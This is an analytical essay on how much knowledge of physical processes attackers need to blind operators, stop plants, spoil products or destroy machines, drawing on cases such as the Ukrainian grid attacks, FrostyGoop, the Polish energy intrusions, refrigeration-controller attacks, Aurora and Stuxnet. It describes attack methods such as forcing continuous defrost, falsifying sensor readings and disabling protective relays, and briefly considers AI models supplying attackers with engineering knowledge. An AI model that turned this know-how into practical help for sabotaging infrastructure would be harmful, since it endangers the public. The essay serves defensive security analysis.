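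The figures for random choices may matter more than the method. With the same arbitrary false value and no other disturbance, 15 of the 16 sensors in the first design eventually caused a shutdown, after 2.7 hours on average, as did seven of the ten in the second, after 1.6 hours on average. An attacker who could falsify a sensor could therefore usually stop the simulated plant without the diagram, but needed it to do so quickly. Nobody intervened during the simulations, whereas operators at a real plant might notice and correct the problem within an hour or two.

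Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues conclude that industrial attacks are easier to prepare than people had thought. Their results support this for shutdowns, at least in simulation. But they describe an emergency shutdown as "process damage", when it is disruption. The simulation ends when the plant exceeds an operating limit, so it doesn't test whether an attacker could defeat the protections and break the equipment. The attacker also didn't have to hide the effect. The result contradicts the idea that every effective attack requires detailed process knowledge, but Green and colleagues had already accepted that attackers without it could cause obvious disruption.

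The attacker is also assumed to start with knowledge that is slow to gather on a real network. To falsify a chosen sensor, an attacker must work out which value belongs to it, and Green and colleagues describe this matching of labels to equipment as slow. The diagram may be easier to get than it sounds, though. Drawings of some plants are public, and some building systems reveal the same information in their network traffic. Researchers listened to the network at the University of Twente for seven weeks and automatically assembled a diagram with 4,771 elements from more than 20 buildings.

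### Three obstacles behind one phrase

When specialists say that attackers lack process knowledge, they may mean general engineering knowledge, documents about a particular plant, or the chance to test an attack. Attackers get these in different ways, and an attacker who has one may still lack another.

General engineering knowledge covers how compressors, pumps or chemical reactions behave and what makes them fail. It is much the same across plants, and a lot of it is public. Krotofil mentions textbooks, equipment manuals that state safety limits, and databases of industrial accidents. An attacker can spend years learning it or recruit someone who already has. It is the kind of knowledge an AI model could most plausibly supply, although only tests can show how well models apply it.

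Textbooks do not cover which valve a label in a particular controller refers to. An attacker needs the plant's own documents for that, and usually has to steal them. Engineering contractors are attractive targets because they hold drawings and program files for many sites. Some companies also expose documents by accident. Krotofil reports that the security company FireEye found a large number of sensitive engineering and purchasing documents on VirusTotal, a public service that checks files for malware, where users had uploaded them without realising that others could download them. Another company, Otorio, found thousands of controller project files there. An AI model might help an attacker make sense of such files, but it cannot supply a drawing that nobody has leaked. Even complete drawings can mislead an attacker, because they do not always show every physical safeguard.

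An attacker who understands a process may still need to test the attack. The engineers who tried to break the water filter understood the process, had the drawings and could operate the plant, but they still had to run the attack to find out how high the pressure would go. Attackers can test some things away from the plant. In August 2026, the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University reported a warning from American agencies about AI-assisted tools for attacking controllers. The activity had so far consisted mainly of reconnaissance, development and testing on PLCs, with no confirmed destruction. A test on a controller can show that it accepts a command, but not what a reactor connected to it would do. An attacker needs a good simulation, a replica or time on the live plant to learn that.

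How much each obstacle matters depends on the attack. The attacks simulated in 2022 needed no rehearsal and hardly any engineering knowledge, and one diagram was enough to make a shutdown fast. The hidden flood in the 2017 experiment required several kinds of plant documents. The difficulty of planned destruction may depend largely on how standard the machine is. Help Net Security attributes the damage at the Israeli food plant to knowledge of refrigeration, which an attacker could learn without seeing that plant's drawings. Destroying a custom-built chemical reactor would probably require far more information about the site, and more testing.

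## How much process knowledge does it take to blind operators or stop a plant?

In the best-documented disruptions, attackers had to know how to use or break the control equipment but needed fairly little knowledge of the physical process it controlled. Making the disruption last was harder. Most victims restored service within hours, often by doing manually what the computers normally did.

### Ukraine, December 2015

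On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within half an hour of each other, leaving about 225,000 customers without electricity. These companies deliver electricity through substations, where large switches called circuit breakers can disconnect a line. The fullest public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the centre through which North American electricity companies share information about threats.

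The attackers had been in the companies' office networks for more than six months. They got in with infected email attachments, stole passwords, and used them to enter the control networks as if they were staff. On the day of the attack, they locked the operators out of their workstations and opened the breakers from the operators' screens. SANS and E-ISAC give a total of at least 27 affected substations, which they consider too low and which must be too low, because one of the three companies alone reported 30.

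Early reports blamed malware that investigators had found on the companies' computers. SANS and E-ISAC concluded that this malware could not have caused the outage and only gave the attackers access or slowed the repairs. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, also states that several people operated the breakers remotely. It relies on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, and the American team could not examine the technical evidence itself.

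Opening a breaker takes little engineering knowledge. Control screens normally show the substations and their breakers, and opening a breaker predictably cuts power to everyone who depends on its line, unless another line supplies them. The three companies used three different control programs, and the attackers had to learn them all, but this was more like learning unfamiliar office software than learning power engineering.

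The rest of the attack was more demanding. The attackers corrupted the firmware of the converters that pass commands from the control centre to the substations, so operators who regained their workstations still could not close the breakers remotely. They also erased computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. SANS and E-ISAC have high confidence that the attackers tested their tools in advance, probably on their own equipment. These steps required a good understanding of the companies' equipment and of how their staff would try to restore power, but very little knowledge of electricity.

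The extra work did not gain the attackers much time. Staff switched to manual operation and restored power after several hours, or three hours at the company that lost 30 substations. The control systems took much longer to recover, and all three companies were still working under constraints when the American alert came out two months later. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low but expect that the companies would rate it as high or critical.

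### Lviv, January 2024

Late on 22 January 2024, during sub-zero weather, attackers interfered with the controllers of a municipal heating company in Lviv, western Ukraine. The attack disrupted heating to more than 600 apartment buildings and repairs took almost two days, according to *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, a brief for Dragos by Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024).

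Ukraine's security service described a smaller incident in The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*, saying that it affected more than 600 households and that the company dealt with the consequences quickly. Dragos got its details from a part of the same service, so one of the figures is probably a mistake. Local media placed the outage in a district of about 100,000 people, which fits 600 buildings much better than 600 households.

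The attackers made the controllers report wrong measurements, and the heating then ran incorrectly. In the hot-water tank example, an attacker would give the controller a false reading showing that the water was already at 60 °C. The controller would turn down the heater, and the water would cool without anything breaking. The attackers also installed the older firmware that stopped operators from monitoring the controllers, but they did not try to destroy the controllers.

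Dragos believes that the attackers used FrostyGoop, malware that can read and change values on any device that uses Modbus, a common industrial protocol from 1979. Nothing in the malware is specific to heating, so the attackers had to find out which values mattered on this type of controller. In *What's the Scoop on FrostyGoop*, a post for SANS, Conway and Parsons point out that the attackers exploited no vulnerability in the industrial equipment. They didn't need one, since Modbus is among the protocols that usually do not check who is sending a command. The attackers may also have practised beforehand. A settings file associated with the malware contained the address of a controller of the same make that was exposed to the internet, and Dragos has medium confidence that the attackers used FrostyGoop on at least one such controller before the attack.

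It is hard to tell from the published accounts how much the attackers knew about heating. They may have worked out which false temperature would make the system cut the heat, or they may have entered arbitrary values and accepted whatever happened. Even the first would mostly require familiarity with a type of controller and with heating in general, not drawings of Lviv's pipes. That is the middle level on the scale that Rosso and colleagues used.

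This simpler attack caused a much longer outage than the one in 2015, probably because recovery took more work. A technician at a substation can close a breaker in moments, while the heating company had to correct its controllers and then reheat buildings that had cooled in freezing weather.

### Poland, December 2025

The attacks on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 had very different effects at different sites. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, covers at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, from August 2026, adds a smaller heat and power plant.

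At the wind and solar farms, the attackers targeted the substations that connect each farm to the grid. They corrupted the firmware or deleted the files of the remote terminal units, the controllers that the regional grid operator uses to monitor and command a site, leaving them inoperable. They also disabled communication devices and, in two cases, the relays that protect the equipment from electrical faults. The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

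The attackers seem to have paid little attention to what each device did. Many devices still had their factory passwords, and the attackers had at least partly automated the destruction, which went through each site's equipment in order of network address.

CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, but says that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* suggests that the same kind of access could affect operations if attackers learned more about how particular sites were configured, or reached many more sites at once.

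The farms may have kept running because the attackers lacked site knowledge, but that explanation fits poorly with Dragos' own attribution. Dragos has moderate confidence that the attackers were Electrum, the group it also blames for the 2015 blackout, and that group knew how to open a breaker. If that is right, the attackers may have preferred a fast, automated attack on many sites to careful work on each one. CERT Polska points to a different group, which Cisco calls Static Tundra, because its infrastructure overlapped with the attackers'. It could not establish whether Sandworm, a group that overlaps with Electrum, took part. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* mentions a formal attribution to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026.

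The heat and power plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been active in its network on and off since March and had shown particular interest in its industrial systems, but they eventually tried to erase data on ordinary computers and servers and did not send commands to boilers or turbines. Security software stopped the erasing program after it had started on more than 100 machines.

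Polish politicians gave conflicting accounts of how serious the attacks were. The prime minister said the system had never been at risk, while a senior minister said they had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's technical findings are closer to the prime minister's account, at least for electricity. How the erasing program would have affected heating if it had succeeded is less clear, because controllers can often keep running without the computers that supervise them.

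Machinery stopped only at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attackers reached it from a wind farm they had already broken into, through a private mobile network that grid operators use to communicate with such sites. After exploring for 11 days, they stopped several controllers and locked them with new passwords. The steam turbine and the process water treatment system shut down, and the plant could no longer produce heat and electricity together.

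The staff began restoring the controllers at about 7:30 a.m., two hours after the attackers' first activity that day. The attackers were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups. CERT Polska describes the outage as short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

The attackers had eleven days to study the power plant, but the surviving logs mostly show them looking for devices and trying to log in to them. They failed to reach some of the motor drives, probably because they had not explored the network thoroughly. On the day of the attack, they kept returning to the plant's control interface, and they checked it again before leaving, most likely to see what they had achieved. They didn't need to know in advance what would stop, because someone who stops several controllers at a power plant can be fairly sure of stopping something important.

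Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that week, and staff at first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. The staff reported the stoppage for information only, and CERT Polska investigated because of what had happened elsewhere on the same day. The maintenance work gave the attackers, perhaps by luck, the kind of cover that Krotofil's cleanup stage is meant to provide. Other brief stoppages have probably been recorded as technical faults, so published cases are likely to understate how often attackers stop equipment.

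### American cases in 2026

On 14 March 2026, staff at the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, found ransomware on the server that ran their control screens. According to StateScoop, they read the gauges by hand for about 16 hours until they installed a replacement server. The plant kept running and the water stayed safe. A city official told The Record that a letter had appeared on a screen but contained no direct demand for money (*North Dakota water treatment plant reports March ransomware attack*). Causing this loss of view required no knowledge of water treatment, and the attackers may not have chosen a waterworks on purpose.

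Attackers also changed the readings on gauges that monitor fuel tanks at American petrol stations, so operators saw incorrect fuel levels. The gauges were on the internet without passwords. Kaspersky ICS CERT, citing CNN, reports that there was no physical damage. Officials suspect hackers linked to Iran, but the attackers left so little evidence that the government may never be sure.

Falsifying a gauge is much easier than hiding a real change to a process, as Green and colleagues did with their flood. The attackers at the petrol stations only falsified the reading. To hide a leak, they would have had to keep the reading plausible as customers bought fuel and tankers delivered more, which would have taken some understanding of the station's business.

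A campaign against programmable logic controllers in the United States caused disruption and financial loss for some victims. The attackers altered the data on operators' displays and copied system files, according to Joshi's *Cyberattacks target US infrastructure, and other cybersecurity news*, written for the World Economic Forum. The FBI, CISA and five other federal bodies issued a joint advisory on the campaign, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), first published on 7 April. Infosecurity Magazine's *Iran‑Backed Threat Actors Hit US CNI Providers via Internet‑Facing OT Assets* dates the attacks to March and lists local government, water and energy among the targets.

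The copied files may matter more than the altered displays if they reveal how a particular plant works, as the engineering documents that worry Lee do. In July, the agencies added guidance on detecting malicious changes to reusable blocks of controller code, according to the copy of the advisory hosted by the American Hospital Association. Changing a controller's program can require more skill than changing a number on a screen, but it can also be crude. The guidance does not establish that anyone has used such changes to produce a planned physical effect.

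Later that month, attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, they shut down the controls for the well and the treatment plant (Fortune, 2026). The town asked residents to save water and relied on its water tower. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) says workers took manual control of the pump and had water flowing again within a couple of hours. Investigators noticed similarities between the Minnesota incidents but had not established whether the same people were responsible.

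### Why it is harder to keep a plant stopped

Stopping equipment is easy partly because engineers design it to be. Operators need to be able to disconnect a line or halt a machine quickly, and for many processes stopping is the safest response to a problem. An attacker can therefore use functions that already exist. For example, Kaspersky ICS CERT reports that in April 2026 a student in Taiwan halted four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by sending a false alarm over the railway's radio system. He had to understand the radios, but the railway's emergency procedures stopped the trains.

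In the published cases, investigators infer what attackers knew from what they did, and an expert who merely switches off a controller leaves much the same traces as a novice. Failed attempts also rarely become public in any detail. Sweden's government disclosed in 2026 that an attack on a thermal power plant the previous spring had failed because of the plant's built-in protection, but little is known about the attackers' skills. It is therefore unclear from these cases how often attempted disruptions fail because attackers don't understand the process, although attackers have repeatedly caused disruption without any visible use of detailed process knowledge.

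To keep a grid down, an attacker has to stop people from restoring it. The 2015 attackers anticipated several of the operators' likely moves but gained only hours, because crews could work the breakers by hand. To gain days, they would have had to make manual restoration impossible or dangerous, or break equipment that takes a long time to replace, and that does require knowledge of power engineering. The 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid apparently attempted something like this and failed.

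That argument depends on operators being competent and having a fallback. Braham had a full water tower and a pump that people could run by hand, and the smaller Polish plant had backups of its controllers' programs. A plant with no backups, or one whose staff have never run it manually, could be out of action for much longer after an equally simple attack. Factories that depend on their office systems are similarly vulnerable. Mackay Sugar in Australia reported a cyberattack on 10 June 2026 and didn't have all three of its mills working again until 26 June. The company's investigation found intruders in its IT systems, and nothing published suggests that they understood the milling process.

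Attackers can also make up for limited engineering knowledge by hitting many sites at once. The Polish farms had similar equipment and often the same factory passwords, so a method that worked at one site worked at others, and technicians had to replace ruined devices at all of them. But according to CERT Polska's analysis, even stopping generation at all 30 farms would not have destabilised Poland's power system. To cause a national blackout, an attacker would have needed control of far more generation or a much better understanding of how the grid responds to losing some.

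## Can an attacker ruin a product without understanding how it is made?

An attacker who doesn't mind being found out can usually ruin a product without understanding how it is made. In a factory that dyes cloth, for example, an attacker who knows only that temperature matters can set the water far too hot or far too cold. The cloth will probably look wrong, and staff will soon notice.

Making cloth that looks fine but fades after a few washes is harder. The attacker has to find a temperature low enough to weaken the dye but high enough for the cloth to pass every check between the factory and the customer. The cloth may be good at 58 °C and so pale at 40 °C that someone stops the line. The right temperature depends on the dye, the fibre, the soaking time and what the inspectors look for.

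### Supermarket freezers, October and November 2026

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers got into the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French shops and warmed the food until it spoiled. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cites a broadcaster's count of about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning* (gHale, 2026), written more than three weeks later, puts the number at up to 700, which may include shops the first reports missed.

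The attackers misused the freezers' defrost function, which periodically warms the coils to melt frost that makes them less effective. According to Xinhua's *France : plusieurs centaines de supermarchés touchés par une cyberattaque* (2026), they forced the defrost to run continuously, with a target temperature of 50 °C. Xinhua puts the possible losses at several million euros. A total of €4 million across 400 shops would mean an average loss of €10,000 worth of food per shop. That is small for an industrial attack, and the total was large only because so many shops had similar equipment.

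On the night of 1 November, a second wave of cyberattacks hit supermarket refrigeration in other European countries. Zorz (2026), in *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*, names Delhaize, Carrefour and Spar in Belgium, Delhaize in Luxembourg, and Coop and Ica in Sweden. gHale adds Estonia, Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands, and Coker (2026), in *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks*, counts at least nine countries. The second wave affected fewer shops, just over 100 according to Kovacs (2026) in *Over 100 European Stores Hit as Supermarket Fridge Attacks Return*.

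Owners had three weeks' warning from the French attack, and some had used it. The head of a Belgian refrigeration company said most of its customers had since moved to a secure connection, although its technicians still spent the night disconnecting equipment. He also said a thorough repair would require physical changes to the units as well as new software. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted by Zorz, said many of the freezers were too old to get a software fix. By 5 November, 53 per cent fewer controllers of the affected types were visible on the internet.

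Nobody had publicly identified the attackers by 6 November, according to Coker. Belgium's national news agency reported that the method was exactly the same as in France. One group may have carried out both attacks, but the press had already described the method, so imitators could have carried out the second.

### The French blood service

One night in November, attackers targeted cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service, the Établissement français du sang (EFS). The rooms held plasma for transfusion and for making medicines. EFS (2026) said in a statement that the rooms' temperature and defrost limits had gone up to very high values. The service's monitoring and alarms revealed the problem, and staff saved all the plasma by regaining control of the rooms or moving it elsewhere.

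*France Blood Service Hack Sends Blood Storage Temperatures to 110°C* (Poireault, 2026) makes the attack sound more dramatic by repeating a newspaper's claim that some rooms, normally kept at −30 °C, reached 110 °C. According to *Après les supermarchés, les pirates des frigos s’attaquent aux réserves de sang* (Pujol, 2026), 110 °C was only the new set point. This is far more plausible, since staff could hardly have rescued frozen plasma from a room hotter than boiling water.

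The president of EFS said that it could have lost samples and plasma intended for patients, and Poireault reports that an on-call technician noticed the rising temperature during the night. The attackers seem to have made much the same change at the blood service as at the shops. The plasma probably survived mainly because the technician noticed in time, rather than because the attackers knew too little about refrigeration.

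### How much refrigeration knowledge did this take?

The attackers had to know that freezers have a defrost function and that leaving it on warms the food. They also had to find the settings that normally keep a defrost short, which they could have learned from a manual or from the controller's screens. They didn't need to know how the compressors worked, which refrigerant the system used or how much food was inside. On the scale Rosso and colleagues used, this level of knowledge falls somewhere between ordinary IT skills and general familiarity with a type of equipment.

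Safety Detective (2019), a website that reviews security products, found that anyone with the default login could defrost one exposed supermarket display case by clicking a button. The site's office secretary, asked to look for similar equipment, quickly found some at a cooling plant in Germany and a hospital in Britain using an ordinary search engine. SecurityWeek pointed out at the time that a defrost could spoil a shop's stock and that the risk was greater in hospitals, where refrigerators can hold blood and organs.

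Plasma spoils at temperatures far below 110 °C, so the attacker had nothing to gain from choosing the set point precisely. The number does not suggest careful engineering, but an expert might have chosen one just as absurd.

Getting into the controllers may well have been harder than spoiling the food. Xinhua reports that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, found a vulnerability in software supplied by Danfoss, the Danish company that made the French shops' controllers. The November attacks also affected controllers from another manufacturer, Copeland. A way into one make of controller may not work on another, but a long defrost spoils food whichever make is used. This would reverse the usual view that gaining access is easier than causing damage, at least for an attacker who only wants to spoil food. The same reasoning doesn't extend to wrecking the refrigeration machinery, as someone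 did at an Israeli food plant earlier in 2026.

### The American warning

On 5 November, CISA, the FBI and the US departments of health, agriculture and transportation warned that attackers were targeting refrigeration controllers around the world, but the warning did not name the attackers or the manufacturers. *FBI issues warning as hackers target grocery store refrigerators* (Marsden, 2026) quotes the FBI referring to three foreign blood service facilities, the same number as the French sites.

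IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026) lists the effects the agencies consider possible: lost stock, shorter equipment life, fire, harm to people who eat badly stored food, and operators being unable to see the current temperature. These include loss of view and physical damage as well as product sabotage. However, the published accounts of the European attacks describe spoiled or threatened stock but no fires.

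Harm to consumers is the most serious item on the list for a food shop, but an obvious attack makes it less likely because staff who find the freezers warm throw the food away. People are more likely to eat the food if nobody realises that it was warm.

The agencies also advise owners to set reasonable limits on the temperatures that equipment will accept, and to raise an alarm when someone tries to exceed them. IntelFusions thinks this may be the most useful advice in practice, because it limits the damage even from an intruder with a valid password. Such limits would be a good defence against someone setting a freezer to 50 °C, but would do less against a small change that stays within them, which is often what a hidden defect needs. At the dye works, for example, 50 °C might be an ordinary temperature for a different fabric.

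### Spoilage behind a normal display

In 2026, the industrial security company Claroty showed how refrigerated goods could spoil without anyone noticing. It studied controllers from Danfoss and Copeland that manage refrigeration for a whole site. Food & Drink Business reports that an attacker could have altered the cooling while the screen kept showing the expected temperatures, with no alarm and no record of the change. Cooling Post describes a live physical test in which Claroty showed that an attacker could use a compromised controller to manipulate refrigeration equipment. Both manufacturers have released fixes, but owners have to install them.

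The attack takes considerable skill with software but little knowledge of refrigeration. This type of controller coordinates the cooling, displays the readings and keeps the temperature records that food-safety rules require, so an attacker who takes it over can interfere with all three. A believable false reading is also easy to invent, because a working freezer stays at nearly the same temperature all day. Hiding the flood was harder for Green and colleagues, because a remote unit had its own sensor.

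Even if the display shows normal temperatures, a shop assistant can tell that something is wrong by picking up a soft tub of ice cream or checking a cheap thermometer that isn't connected to the controller. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the supermarket attackers tried to falsify the readings, and with a defrost running all night, doing so would have made little difference by morning.

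Some medicines are more vulnerable because a dose that has been too warm can look exactly like a good one. A pharmacist can't test every dose and relies largely on the temperature record. If that record comes from the compromised controller, an attacker could hide the spoilage without knowing any pharmacology. The blood service's alarms show the value of monitoring that still works when a supplier's system is compromised.

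### fast16

The 2005 malware fast16, which the research group SentinelLabs uncovered about 20 years later, is at the other extreme. It spread through Windows networks and quietly changed the results of engineering simulations, which engineers use to predict how a design will behave before they build it. A design office's product is its designs, and an engineer who trusts a false result may produce a defective one. The malware did not act on industrial machinery, so this was not an attack on a plant in the usual sense.

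The security company Symantec found three mechanisms for corrupting the calculations, according to Help Net Security. One acted only in simulations of explosions and compression, and only when the simulated material was denser than any metal is under ordinary conditions. Uranium and plutonium reach such densities when explosives compress them in a nuclear weapon. Another altered a calculation used only for high explosives.

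These conditions show that the attackers knew which physical features distinguish a weapons simulation from ordinary engineering work, and where in the software the relevant calculation took place. Help Net Security concludes that they understood nuclear weapon design well enough to corrupt it selectively. That seems right, although a team of programmers advised by a weapons physicist is more likely than one person who knew both subjects.

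The narrow conditions probably also helped to hide the malware. Engineers commonly check simulation software on problems with known answers, and they would soon have noticed an error that appeared in every calculation. With fast16, someone who used the same program to study a car crash or a bridge would have got correct results. The malware's ability to spread may have helped too, since a colleague who repeated a calculation on another infected computer could have got the same wrong answer.

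The code is good evidence of what the attackers knew, but not of whether they ruined anyone's design. If a false simulation result disagrees with a test explosion, engineers may eventually suspect the program. To avoid that, the attackers would have needed errors large enough to mislead the designers but small enough to look like ordinary uncertainty. Choosing such errors takes knowledge of both physics and how weapons designers work.

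### How much of the difference is concealment?

The gap in knowledge could simply reflect that nuclear weapons are harder to understand than freezers. A better test is to consider an attack on the same target that doesn't need to stay hidden. An attacker who only wanted to spoil the weapons designers' work could have scrambled every result on their computers, or deleted the files, without knowing any nuclear physics. The designers would have noticed, reinstalled their software and repeated the calculations, perhaps losing a few weeks. Most of the expertise in fast16 went into producing false results that its victims would believe.

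The same is true of Krotofil's expensive paracetamol. An attacker could easily make a batch that fails its purity test, but to get an impure batch past the test, they would need to know the chemistry and the laboratory's methods, or have a way to falsify the results.

Concealment doesn't always require knowledge of the process. If the factory's only evidence of quality comes from the system under attack, an attacker can falsify that evidence without altering the chemistry. But when the manufacturer tests samples on separate equipment, the attacker has to understand the product well enough to create a defect that those tests won't detect.

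## What did it take to destroy machines on purpose?

To break a machine, an attacker has to push it beyond what it can withstand and keep its protections from stopping this in time. Few known attackers have tried. The best-documented cases are a laboratory test on a generator in 2007, the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges, an attack on a Ukrainian electricity transmission station in 2016, and one on refrigeration at an Israeli food plant in May 2026.

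### Aurora, 2007

In a March 2007 test called Aurora, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by sending it digital commands. *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019) gives the generator's weight as 27 tons. Mike Assante, who led the test, later co-wrote the paper that ranks industrial attacks by difficulty.

The current in a power grid changes direction many times a second, and every generator on the grid has to turn in step with it. A generator that loses its connection soon drifts out of step. If it reconnects while out of step, the far more powerful grid wrenches its heavy rotor back into line almost instantly, and the force can ruin the machine. The Idaho engineers produced this shock through a protective relay, a device that monitors the current and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault.

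Joseph Weiss, a specialist in control system security, writes in The Christian Science Monitor's *Industrial control systems* that electrical engineers had understood this danger for more than 100 years. Until the test, however, most people in the industry thought it could only happen by accident. The team could therefore rely on known physics, but they had to see that a relay, which exists to protect equipment, could also damage it.

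The test is good evidence that commands can break a generator, but weak evidence about who could do it. The engineers worked at a national laboratory, on a machine whose wiring they knew. They didn't have to break into a network, and no operator was trying to stop them. Weiss himself calls it a demonstration rather than a traditional hack. At a working power station, an attacker would first have to find out how the generator connects to the grid and whether the owner has installed hardware that blocks a badly timed reconnection.

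In 2014, the US Department of Homeland Security accidentally released more than 800 pages about the test while answering a request about a different event also called Aurora. Weiss complained in 2017 that very few American utilities had installed the protective hardware, yet he cites no malicious attack of this kind in the ten years after the test. The apparent lack of attacks might mean that attackers needed more than published engineering knowledge, but they may also have had no reason to wreck a generator, and governments that could do it may have feared the response.

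Opening a breaker cuts the power whenever it happens, but whether reconnecting it damages machines depends on the timing and on which machines share the line. Weiss describes the opening of breakers in Ukraine in 2015 as the first step of an Aurora attack, and says only the attackers know why they didn't take the second step, reconnection. This description makes destruction sound like a smaller addition to disruption than it is.

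### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is still the clearest case of engineered destruction. The centrifuges it attacked at Natanz were tall, thin cylinders that spun uranium gas at high speed to separate the form of uranium that reactors and weapons use. Iran connected them in groups called cascades, in which the gas passed from machine to machine.

The malware had two variants, which attacked the centrifuges in different ways. According to Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the older variant was meant to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Symantec analysed an early copy and traced it back to at least 2007. The later variant changed the speed of the rotors, which strains them and can make them vibrate dangerously.

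The older variant required more detailed knowledge of Natanz. Iran's centrifuges often broke down, so its engineers had built a protection system that isolated failing machines and released excess pressure while the rest kept running. According to Langner, the malware took over this system and showed the operators recordings of normal readings while the pressure rose. The attackers had to know how a centrifuge behaves, how Iran had arranged its cascades, and how the protection system worked. A textbook might have taught them about centrifuges, but Iran had designed the protection system for its own plant.

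Langner also thinks the attackers could have broken many more centrifuges at once, but preferred to wear them out slowly so that the Iranians would blame their own equipment. Slowik gave a similar account in a talk that The CyberWire reported in *Process integrity as central to ICS security* (2019). He said that Stuxnet made the enrichment process more erratic, which raised the failure rate, and altered the readings so that the cause was hard to diagnose. The operators stopped trusting their equipment, and Iran's leaders stopped trusting the scientists. As with fast16, part of the expertise went into concealment. Destroying the centrifuges in a single night might have required less knowledge, but the attackers would still have had to get past the protection system.

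The attackers reportedly tested Stuxnet on real centrifuges first. The New York Times wrote in January 2011 that Israel had done this at its Dimona nuclear complex, on machines almost identical to Iran's. In the same newspaper in 2012, David Sanger described American tests on centrifuges that Libya had given up along with its nuclear programme, and wrote that the wreckage of one ended up on a table in the White House Situation Room. These accounts rely on unnamed officials, and neither government has acknowledged the operation. They are plausible, though, because it would be hard to work out exactly how a particular rotor fails without destroying some in tests.

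Estimates of the centrifuges lost usually start at about 1,000. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, reached that figure in 2010 from the reports of international inspectors. Kim Zetter's book *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014) gives a range of 1,000 to 2,000 over a few months. The inspectors could count how many centrifuges Iran replaced, but not how many of those Stuxnet had broken. Zetter writes that Natanz had about 8,700 centrifuges and Iran normally replaced up to 10 per cent of them a year. If the replacements took four months, ordinary breakage would account for about 290, leaving roughly 700 to 1,700 for Stuxnet. Even this range may be too high, since Iran may have removed some working machines as a precaution.

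Weiss divides Stuxnet's code into parts that would work with any controller, parts specific to Siemens equipment, and parts specific to the centrifuges. He argues that attackers could apply the approach to turbines and substations without much difficulty, because engineers know those machines much better than they know centrifuges. The general parts would save an attacker a lot of programming, but the attacker would have to rewrite the centrifuge-specific parts for each new kind of machine, which requires knowing how that machine breaks.

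He also attributes much of Stuxnet's success to close coordination between IT, control system and physical security teams. He writes that very few people understand all three of the physical process, the control system and the weaknesses of IT. Expertise in running a plant is not quite enough. When Weiss asked control specialists at a large petrochemical organisation how they would cause damage, some stared blankly and others looked horrified. Krotofil's engineers had much the same trouble and could think only of adding salt to the cookies.

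### Ukraine, December 2016

The attackers who disrupted Ukraine's grid in 2016 also seem to have tried to destroy equipment, but failed. Because both efforts involved the same attackers and target, they can be compared unusually directly.

Just before midnight, malware opened every circuit breaker at a transmission station north of Kyiv. The security company ESET named the malware Industroyer. Dragos' 2017 report *CRASHOVERRIDE*, titled after Dragos' own name for the malware, dates the attack to 17 December. In eSecurity Planet's *Malware Behind Ukraine Blackout Analyzed*, ESET's Anton Cherepanov explains that the attackers only had to make the malware use the grid's communication protocols and didn't need to look for flaws in them.

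Cutting the power therefore took about as little electrical engineering as it had in 2015, but much more programming, because the malware could send the commands itself in four protocols. The station's operators restored power after about an hour. Slowik's *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) calls the direct effects "rather unimpressive" given what the malware could do.

ESET had also found a component that could disable a type of Siemens protective relay. It used a flaw that Siemens had fixed in 2015, but many utilities had not installed the fix. The component was puzzling because the attackers had only switched the power off, and a protective relay does little on a line without power. It would make sense if, as Slowik thinks, the attackers meant to leave equipment unprotected when staff restored the power.

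His evidence is the order of events. Greenberg reports that Dragos got the utility's network logs from a government body it declined to name. The logs showed that the attackers cut the power first, wiped the station's computers about an hour later, and only then tried to disable four relays. That last step failed when the malware sent its messages to the wrong network addresses, probably because of a configuration mistake. The operators may also have restored the power before the attackers tried to disable the relays, and backup relays might have prevented any damage.

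To cause a blackout, the attackers needed only the breakers to accept a valid command. Causing damage also required the relays to stop working, any backups to fail, the staff to restore power without noticing these failures, and the returning current to be dangerously high. If each of these four conditions had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all four would be 1 in 16. Nobody knows the real odds, but a plan with several uncertain steps will fail more often than one with a single reliable step.

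However, the attackers were apparently stopped by a networking mistake, not a power engineering one. They seem to have understood what the relays were for and how Ukrainian crews would react, having seen those crews at work during the 2015 blackout. Automation may also have hurt them, because a person can notice that a command had no effect and try again, while automated malware may carry on regardless. The case supports the view that destruction is harder than disruption, but it is weak evidence that this is because attackers don't understand the industrial process.

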